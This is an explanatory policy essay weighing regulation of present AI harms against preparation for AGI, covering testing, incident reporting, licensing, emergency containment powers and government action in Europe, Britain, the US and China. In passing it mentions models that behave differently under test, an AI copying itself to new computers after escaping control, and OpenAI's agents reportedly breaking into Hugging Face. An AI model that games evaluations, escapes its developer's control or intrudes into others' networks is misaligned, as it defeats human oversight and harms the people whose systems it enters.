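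Bernardi and colleagues describe three ways to adapt: avoiding the harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. To protect a power grid, for example, governments can agree to pursue attackers across borders, which deters some attacks. Grid operators can share warnings and use AI to strengthen their defences, so that fewer attacks succeed. Spare equipment, repair plans and compensation limit the damage from those that do. These examples are illustrations, and Bernardi and colleagues don't claim that any one of them would work.

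The table applies the test to five measures that people on both sides have proposed.

| Measure | Use against present harms | Use if AGI comes | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Checks whether products work and treat people fairly | Looks for dangerous abilities before release | Models that behave differently under test |
| Incident reporting | Brings faults to light after customers suffer | Gives warning of early failures of control | A first failure that nobody can reverse |
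| Cyber and biological defence | Protects hospitals from hackers and limits ordinary epidemics | Makes attacks with more capable AI harder | Discrimination, privacy and an AI that outmatches the defenders |
| State expertise | Helps officials write and enforce rules for current products | Helps ministers judge warnings in a crisis | The legal power to act |
| Income support | Helps workers whom software has replaced | Cushions a much larger loss of jobs | Loss of control, and job losses too large for the scheme |

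Independent testing matters to ordinary buyers, such as hospitals choosing software, as well as to ministries and security agencies, because a model's published scores can mislead any of them. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation in a public ranking, and that this version differed substantially from the one it released. They also cite research in which outside testers often obtained much lower scores than developers had published.

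Incident reports are useful only if someone can act on them. California has required developers of frontier models to file them since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues argue that such laws assume the official who receives a report can find the cause, contain the problem and repair the damage. They think a government with only some of those abilities may in effect have none. That claim goes too far for minor faults, since a regulator that can't contain an AI can still order a company to compensate its customers. The claim is more plausible for an AI that is spreading across computers in several countries.

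Cyber and biological defence has the strongest claim to serve both agendas, because hackers and epidemics already do great damage without AGI. But it helps only some of the people harmed by today's AI. Better defences will reduce some fraud and data theft, but they won't help a borrower whom a bank's software has unfairly rejected.

Experts can switch subjects more easily than laboratories can, but a minister also needs experts who disagree. Hallett found that British ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion before the pandemic, and that "groupthink" often weakened the advice. A government that recruits all its AI experts from the leading developers could repeat that mistake. If it also hired people who have studied discrimination or consumer protection, they would help with present harms and might find errors in the plans for AGI.

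Bernardi and colleagues class income support as a remedy in their framework, and point out that compensation could exceed the wages people had lost, leaving them financially better off. Sarma and colleagues add that voters may stop supporting investment in AI if the government neglects the people AI displaces. A system for paying people would help whenever AGI arrives, but generous payments for millions depend on when it arrives, because the government could afford them only if AI had also made the country much richer or if it cut other spending.

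### Where the agendas compete for money and time

Even when a measure serves both agendas, both sides could agree that it is useful and still vote against funding it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million spent on discrimination inspectors averts 10 million of present harm, a million spent on research into controlling AGI averts an average of 10 million of future harm, and a million spent on independent testers averts 6 million of each. Testing is the best use of the money for anyone who counts both kinds of harm, because it averts 12 million in total. But someone who counts only one kind would prefer the specialised programme, which averts 10 million of that harm instead of 6 million.

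Legislative time is harder to share. Suppose a bill on present harms would do 10 units of good and has an 80% chance of passing, so it is worth 8 units on average. Adding a clause on AGI would do 3 more units of good but attract opposition that lowers the chance to 60%. The combined bill would be worth 7.8, so the minister should leave the clause out. If the clause lowered the chance only to 70%, the combined bill would be worth 9.1 and she should include it. She can learn more about how the clause would affect the bill's chances from the people who manage votes in parliament than from any forecast of AGI.

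### Open weights and licensed firms

People disagree about the open release of model weights within each agenda as well as between the two. Bernardi and colleagues say it brings more innovation, a less concentrated market, less concentrated decision-making power, and easier outside scrutiny. Campaigners against the power of large technology companies value all of these. But people have also used open models to make sexual images of others without consent and images of child abuse, so some victims of present harms have good reason to want limits. Those who fear AGI usually want limits too, because small teams can cheaply remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights.

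Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation can ease this conflict. A society with good defences against a particular AI ability can allow open release of models that have it. Without those defences, it has few ways to avoid the harm other than restricting openness. Because a release can't be undone, a government could permit open release one ability at a time, starting with the abilities it has tested its defences against.

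If licences allow only a few firms to build the most capable models, inspectors have fewer places to watch, but those firms gain power over prices, jobs and public information. This should also worry people planning for AGI, since concentration of power is one of the four crises in the pilot.

The choice of threshold affects how many developers need a licence. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If licences were required above a fixed level of ability, falling costs would bring in more and more small developers, and eventually perhaps private individuals. Bernardi and colleagues think rules that cover only the leading models at any given time may remain workable for longer. Such rules would spare small developers, but they would also stop covering older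 models that were still dangerous, so Bernardi and colleagues want to combine them with adaptation.

### Emergency powers

The two agendas conflict most over emergency powers, because the powers that matter most in the worst crises can also do the most damage when a government misuses them. In the pilot, the only capabilities needed in existential scenarios but not in other global catastrophes were containment measures, which cut off computing power, models, systems in use or infrastructure. A government could use these powers against a news service or messaging company to silence its critics. It could also mistakenly shut down software that a hospital needs.

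Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to repair ordinary policymaking. In a passage in the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue that this would help with all future harms from technology and with democracy more generally. Their advice suits harms that develop over months, but a parliament can't debate each step while an AI is copying itself to new computers.

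The minister could choose a limited version of the power. The law could allow an official to cut off a named system for 72 hours on evidence that it had escaped its developer's control. It could also require a judge's approval for any extension and compensate customers who lost an essential service. These limits would protect people from a government that acted in bad faith. They would also exclude some emergencies, such as a model that could help make a biological weapon but was still under its developer's control. Before the vote, the minister would need to decide whether ordinary law could deal with those emergencies quickly enough.

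## How governments have divided their effort

Other governments facing the minister's choice had answered it in different ways by December 2026. The European Union had binding rules for both agendas. Britain had a large team that tested advanced models, but no general law on AI. In the United States, several states had legislated on both present and more advanced AI, while the federal government had relied mainly on voluntary promises.

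### Europe's two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act deals with the two agendas, governing present AI and preparing for AGI, in separate chapters. The chapter on general-purpose models requires developers to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists four dangers: mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able, without deciding whether any model counts as AGI, to evaluate a model itself and to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

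The chapter on high-risk systems protects people such as job applicants, borrowers, students and asylum seekers when software makes or influences important decisions about them. Companies will have to check their training data for bias, keep records and make sure a person can overrule the system. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 and August 2028.

When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready and that it wanted to reduce the burden on business. Neither reason concerns AGI, though a rejected applicant might reasonably conclude that Europe has put advanced AI first. The EU has also banned some present uses of AI outright since February 2025, including software that infers employees' emotions at work, and its ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December. The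 applicant can still sue under older discrimination law, though she will find it harder to prove her case without the records that the postponed rules require.

### Britain's two-year horizon

Britain's AI Security Institute tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. In February 2025 the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is the clearest case of an official body dropping a main concern of the present-harms agenda. But the government also gave the institute a team to study criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child abuse, so its choice of security over fairness still covers some problems that already exist.

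Britain takes AGI less seriously in its planning documents than at its testing institute. Its National Security Risk Assessment ranks dangers by likelihood and impact. The assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year, according to Mengesha and colleagues. It also classes AI as a chronic influence on other risks, while most of its entries are sudden emergencies.

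The likelihood floor would probably not exclude AGI. Toby Ord estimates a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, or about 4.4% a year if the chance is the same each year. Even if only one arrival in 100 led to a catastrophe, the annual risk would be more than 40 times the floor. An assessor who thought only one arrival in 100,000 would do so would leave AGI out, but nobody has a reliable way to choose between the two estimates.

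The two-year horizon is a bigger obstacle. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast is earlier than most, thinks expert-level AI will probably arrive after January 2029, too late for an assessment made today to cover. If officials wait until a danger is two years away, they still have time to hire testers, but not to pass and enforce a major law or negotiate a treaty.

Other British planning partly makes up for this. *AI Scenarios 2030*, an exercise by the Government Office for Science, describes five scenarios, including "Take-off", in which AI advances quickly. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that it explores what might happen more than what the government would have to do. A separate National Capabilities Assessment tested all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities in 2026, and for the first time a team deliberately looked for weaknesses in the results. That approach doesn't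 depend on a forecast, so officials could use it for AI. They would have to check which of the 23 capabilities would work in each of the five scenarios.

### What American law requires

American legislators have passed laws on both agendas, and most of them are narrow. The table gives examples.

| Government | Law on a present use | Law on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| California | Companies that offer companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts (since January 2026) | The largest frontier developers must publish safety plans and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days (since January 2026) |
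| New York | Employers in New York City must obtain a bias audit before using software to choose staff (enforced since July 2023) | Large frontier developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours (from January 2027) |
| Federal government | Online platforms must remove sexual images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request (since May 2026) | The Defense Department must study AGI and report to Congress by the end of January 2027 |

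Since January 2026, Illinois has also barred employers from using AI that discriminates against workers, and it requires them to tell workers when AI is involved in a decision about them. In 2024, Colorado passed a much broader law against discrimination by AI but postponed it in 2025.

Section 1535 of the annual defence act for fiscal year 2026 is the most direct federal instruction to plan for AGI. It requires a Defense Department steering committee to study where the technology is heading, what rival countries are building, and how the department should adopt and govern systems more advanced than any that exist. The committee can do this without settling on a date for AGI's arrival. However, its work covers the department's own use of AI and gives nobody authority over the companies that would build AGI.

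### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Federal policy towards those companies is almost entirely voluntary. Under an executive order issued in early summer, developers can choose to submit new models for a 30-day safety review. In a September article in Business Standard, the journalists Sanger and Volz call the review "full of loopholes" because open-source models are exempt. The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September is one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client guide, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

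According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies have since promised to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and they want the independent committee that will judge compliance to meet by 31 January 2027. If they keep to these dates, the whole system will be running four months after the signing, sooner than any law on the subject could have been ready. But the promise is only "morally binding", as President Trump put it, so a company that hires a lenient auditor or later stops cooperating will not have broken the law.

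On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and officials from the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The membership covers both agendas to some extent, since the Federal Trade Commission protects consumers. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the force's charter calls for a review of how the government learns of breaches and other incidents, and for better ways to respond "under existing authorities".

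That phrase limits what the force can recommend. If Clayton's team finds that no official can legally make a cloud company shut down an escaped model, the charter gives it little room to propose a new power. Leading the field is another of the force's priorities. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high", as AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports, and argued that being ahead would put America in a better position to deal with the dangers.

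### Talks with China

In late September, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the United States and China agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, Axios reported. The United States calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference in names matters little for the incident channel, which officials would use to discuss a particular system after an accident, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty limiting superintelligence, where the two sides would have to define what they were giving up.

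The agreement is only a first step. On 29 September, days after it became public, Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews. The superpowers' missile treaty took years even though its negotiators agreed on the subject from the start. But an incident channel is useful whenever AGI arrives. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network next year, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating it as an attack by the United States.

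### What the new Congress can pass

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They will have at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026). The party plans to introduce many bills on AI and data centres in January, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

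Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so if all Democrats voted together, they would still need up to six Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require as many as 13 Republican senators and about 35 House Republicans. Republicans and the White House therefore have a large say in which agenda advances, and Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation.

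US proposals cover both present AI and more advanced systems. Senator Bernie Sanders told NPR that people worry about their jobs, privacy and children's mental health, and he also wants to ban superintelligence (McQue, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, 2026). The leading ideas listed in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) mostly concern advanced models: federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch". A bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

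Sanders's own bill goes furthest. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and stop developers from training or modifying advanced models until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The bill would also permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most fields of thought or could destroy or disempower humanity. Anyone who recklessly broke some of its provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The pause has no fixed end and could last for years if the department wrote rules as slowly as the EU did. Sanders plans to revive the bill in January, but in this form it is unlikely to survive a veto.

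A more modest bill might combine the two agendas for practical reasons. In March the White House asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about AI, which are all concerns about present AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with that list. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes the parties can agree on "addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. A child safety clause could therefore make a bill on catastrophic risk easier for the president to sign, unlike the AGI clause in the invented bill, which lost the bill votes.

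Congress can also attach measures to a bill that the president can hardly refuse. Wiblin, who wants much stronger regulation, suggests using the annual defence act, and the duty to study AGI became law that way. He also points out that committees can make company staff answer questions under oath without a new law. The first weeks of the session would be a good time to question them, because the Defense Department's study, the accord's first committee meeting and Clayton's report should all come within a few days of 31 January.

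### What voters want

In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". People might say this because they fear for their jobs or because they fear extinction, so a legislator can't tell from the result which agenda to put first. The Associated Press also reports that Americans overwhelmingly want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. This comes closer to support for preparing for advanced AI, although patients who want doctors to control the software hospitals use today might also hold that view.

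*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. The question combines fear of the technology with anger about local building projects and electricity bills, and voters could call several issues major. Wiblin, who has good reason to emphasise AI, thinks it was only the fourth or fifth most important cause of the Republicans' defeat. A poll that asked people to divide a fixed sum between fraud inspectors and AGI research would be more useful to the minister than either the voter poll or Wiblin's ranking.

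### Whether one agenda displaced the other

Existing laws give little support to the claim that preparing for AGI crowds out protections from present AI. California's governor signed the state's law on frontier developers and its law on companion chatbots within about two weeks of each other in autumn 2025. If legislative time there were as scarce as critics fear, one law would be expected to have delayed the other.

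The Senate's record from 2023 and 2024 is similar, though less encouraging. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine private forums on AI, to which technology executives had extraordinary access. Hickok and Rotenberg recount that bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed despite support from both parties. The Senate passed no law on catastrophic risk either, which weakens any claim that the executives' talk of extinction was to blame. The report that came out of the forums emphasised funding, and recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safe. Schumer blamed Republicans for the failures, while Hickok and Rotenberg blame the secrecy, but neither explanation requires one agenda to have defeated the other.

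The wish to build AI quickly and cheaply has hindered both agendas more than they have hindered each other. Complaints about the burden on companies helped delay the rules on discrimination in Europe and Colorado. In Washington, the fear of losing to China has been an argument against slowing frontier development and against regulation in general. Campaigners for job applicants and researchers who fear loss of control therefore often have the same opponents.

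Federal preemption could change this in 2027. A draft bill by a Democrat and a Republican in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI. Anthropic's draft, which would let the federal government block dangerous models, would also override some state laws, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports. If Congress prepared for more advanced AI by accepting strict tests for frontier models, and cancelled every state AI law in exchange, Illinois workers would lose their protection against biased software. Congress could avoid that by overriding only state laws on the subjects the federal law covers. Lawmakers have not yet agreed whether to override state laws at all.

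### Forecasts, warnings and incidents

Governments took several steps before any AI had caused a major security incident. Britain hired its first testers in 2023, amid warnings from prominent researchers. California and New York had acted, and the defence act had been written, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. These measures are mostly cheap. They pay for expertise, require reports or order a study, and none stops a developer from training a model. The EU is the main exception, since the Commission can restrict a model's sale.

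Forecasts alone seem to have had little influence on Congress. Expected dates for AGI had been moving earlier for years, yet Sanger and Volz report that until September many members associated AI mainly with unpopular data centres. The break-in did not change that immediately. Most of the proposals came after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September and publicly accused the leading companies of racing to build systems they said they feared. The kill-switch bill appeared a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, but its sponsors may well have begun drafting it earlier. Lawmakers also had reason to look active because an election was approaching.

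The June order fits neither pattern. Crowell & Moring's lawyers think it was a reaction to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. If they are right, the White House acted in response to new model capabilities, before the summer's worst incident, much as an if-then commitment would require. But it chose a voluntary review, and the company whose agents escaped in July was one the order was meant for.

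Sanger and Volz cite Vice President Dick Cheney as a precedent for acting on small probabilities. He held that the government had to respond to even a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon. But he adopted that rule only after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the best-known American policy of this kind was itself a response to an incident.

Wiblin expects the same to happen with AI, and he wants people to draft good laws now for the weeks after the next shock. He thinks that by then the public may want to punish AI companies, and that many of the legislators involved will know little about AI. A finished draft would help them if it suited the incident. But a bill written for an escaped model would do little about a pandemic started with AI's help, so the drafters would need several versions and would have to keep revising them until an incident occurred.
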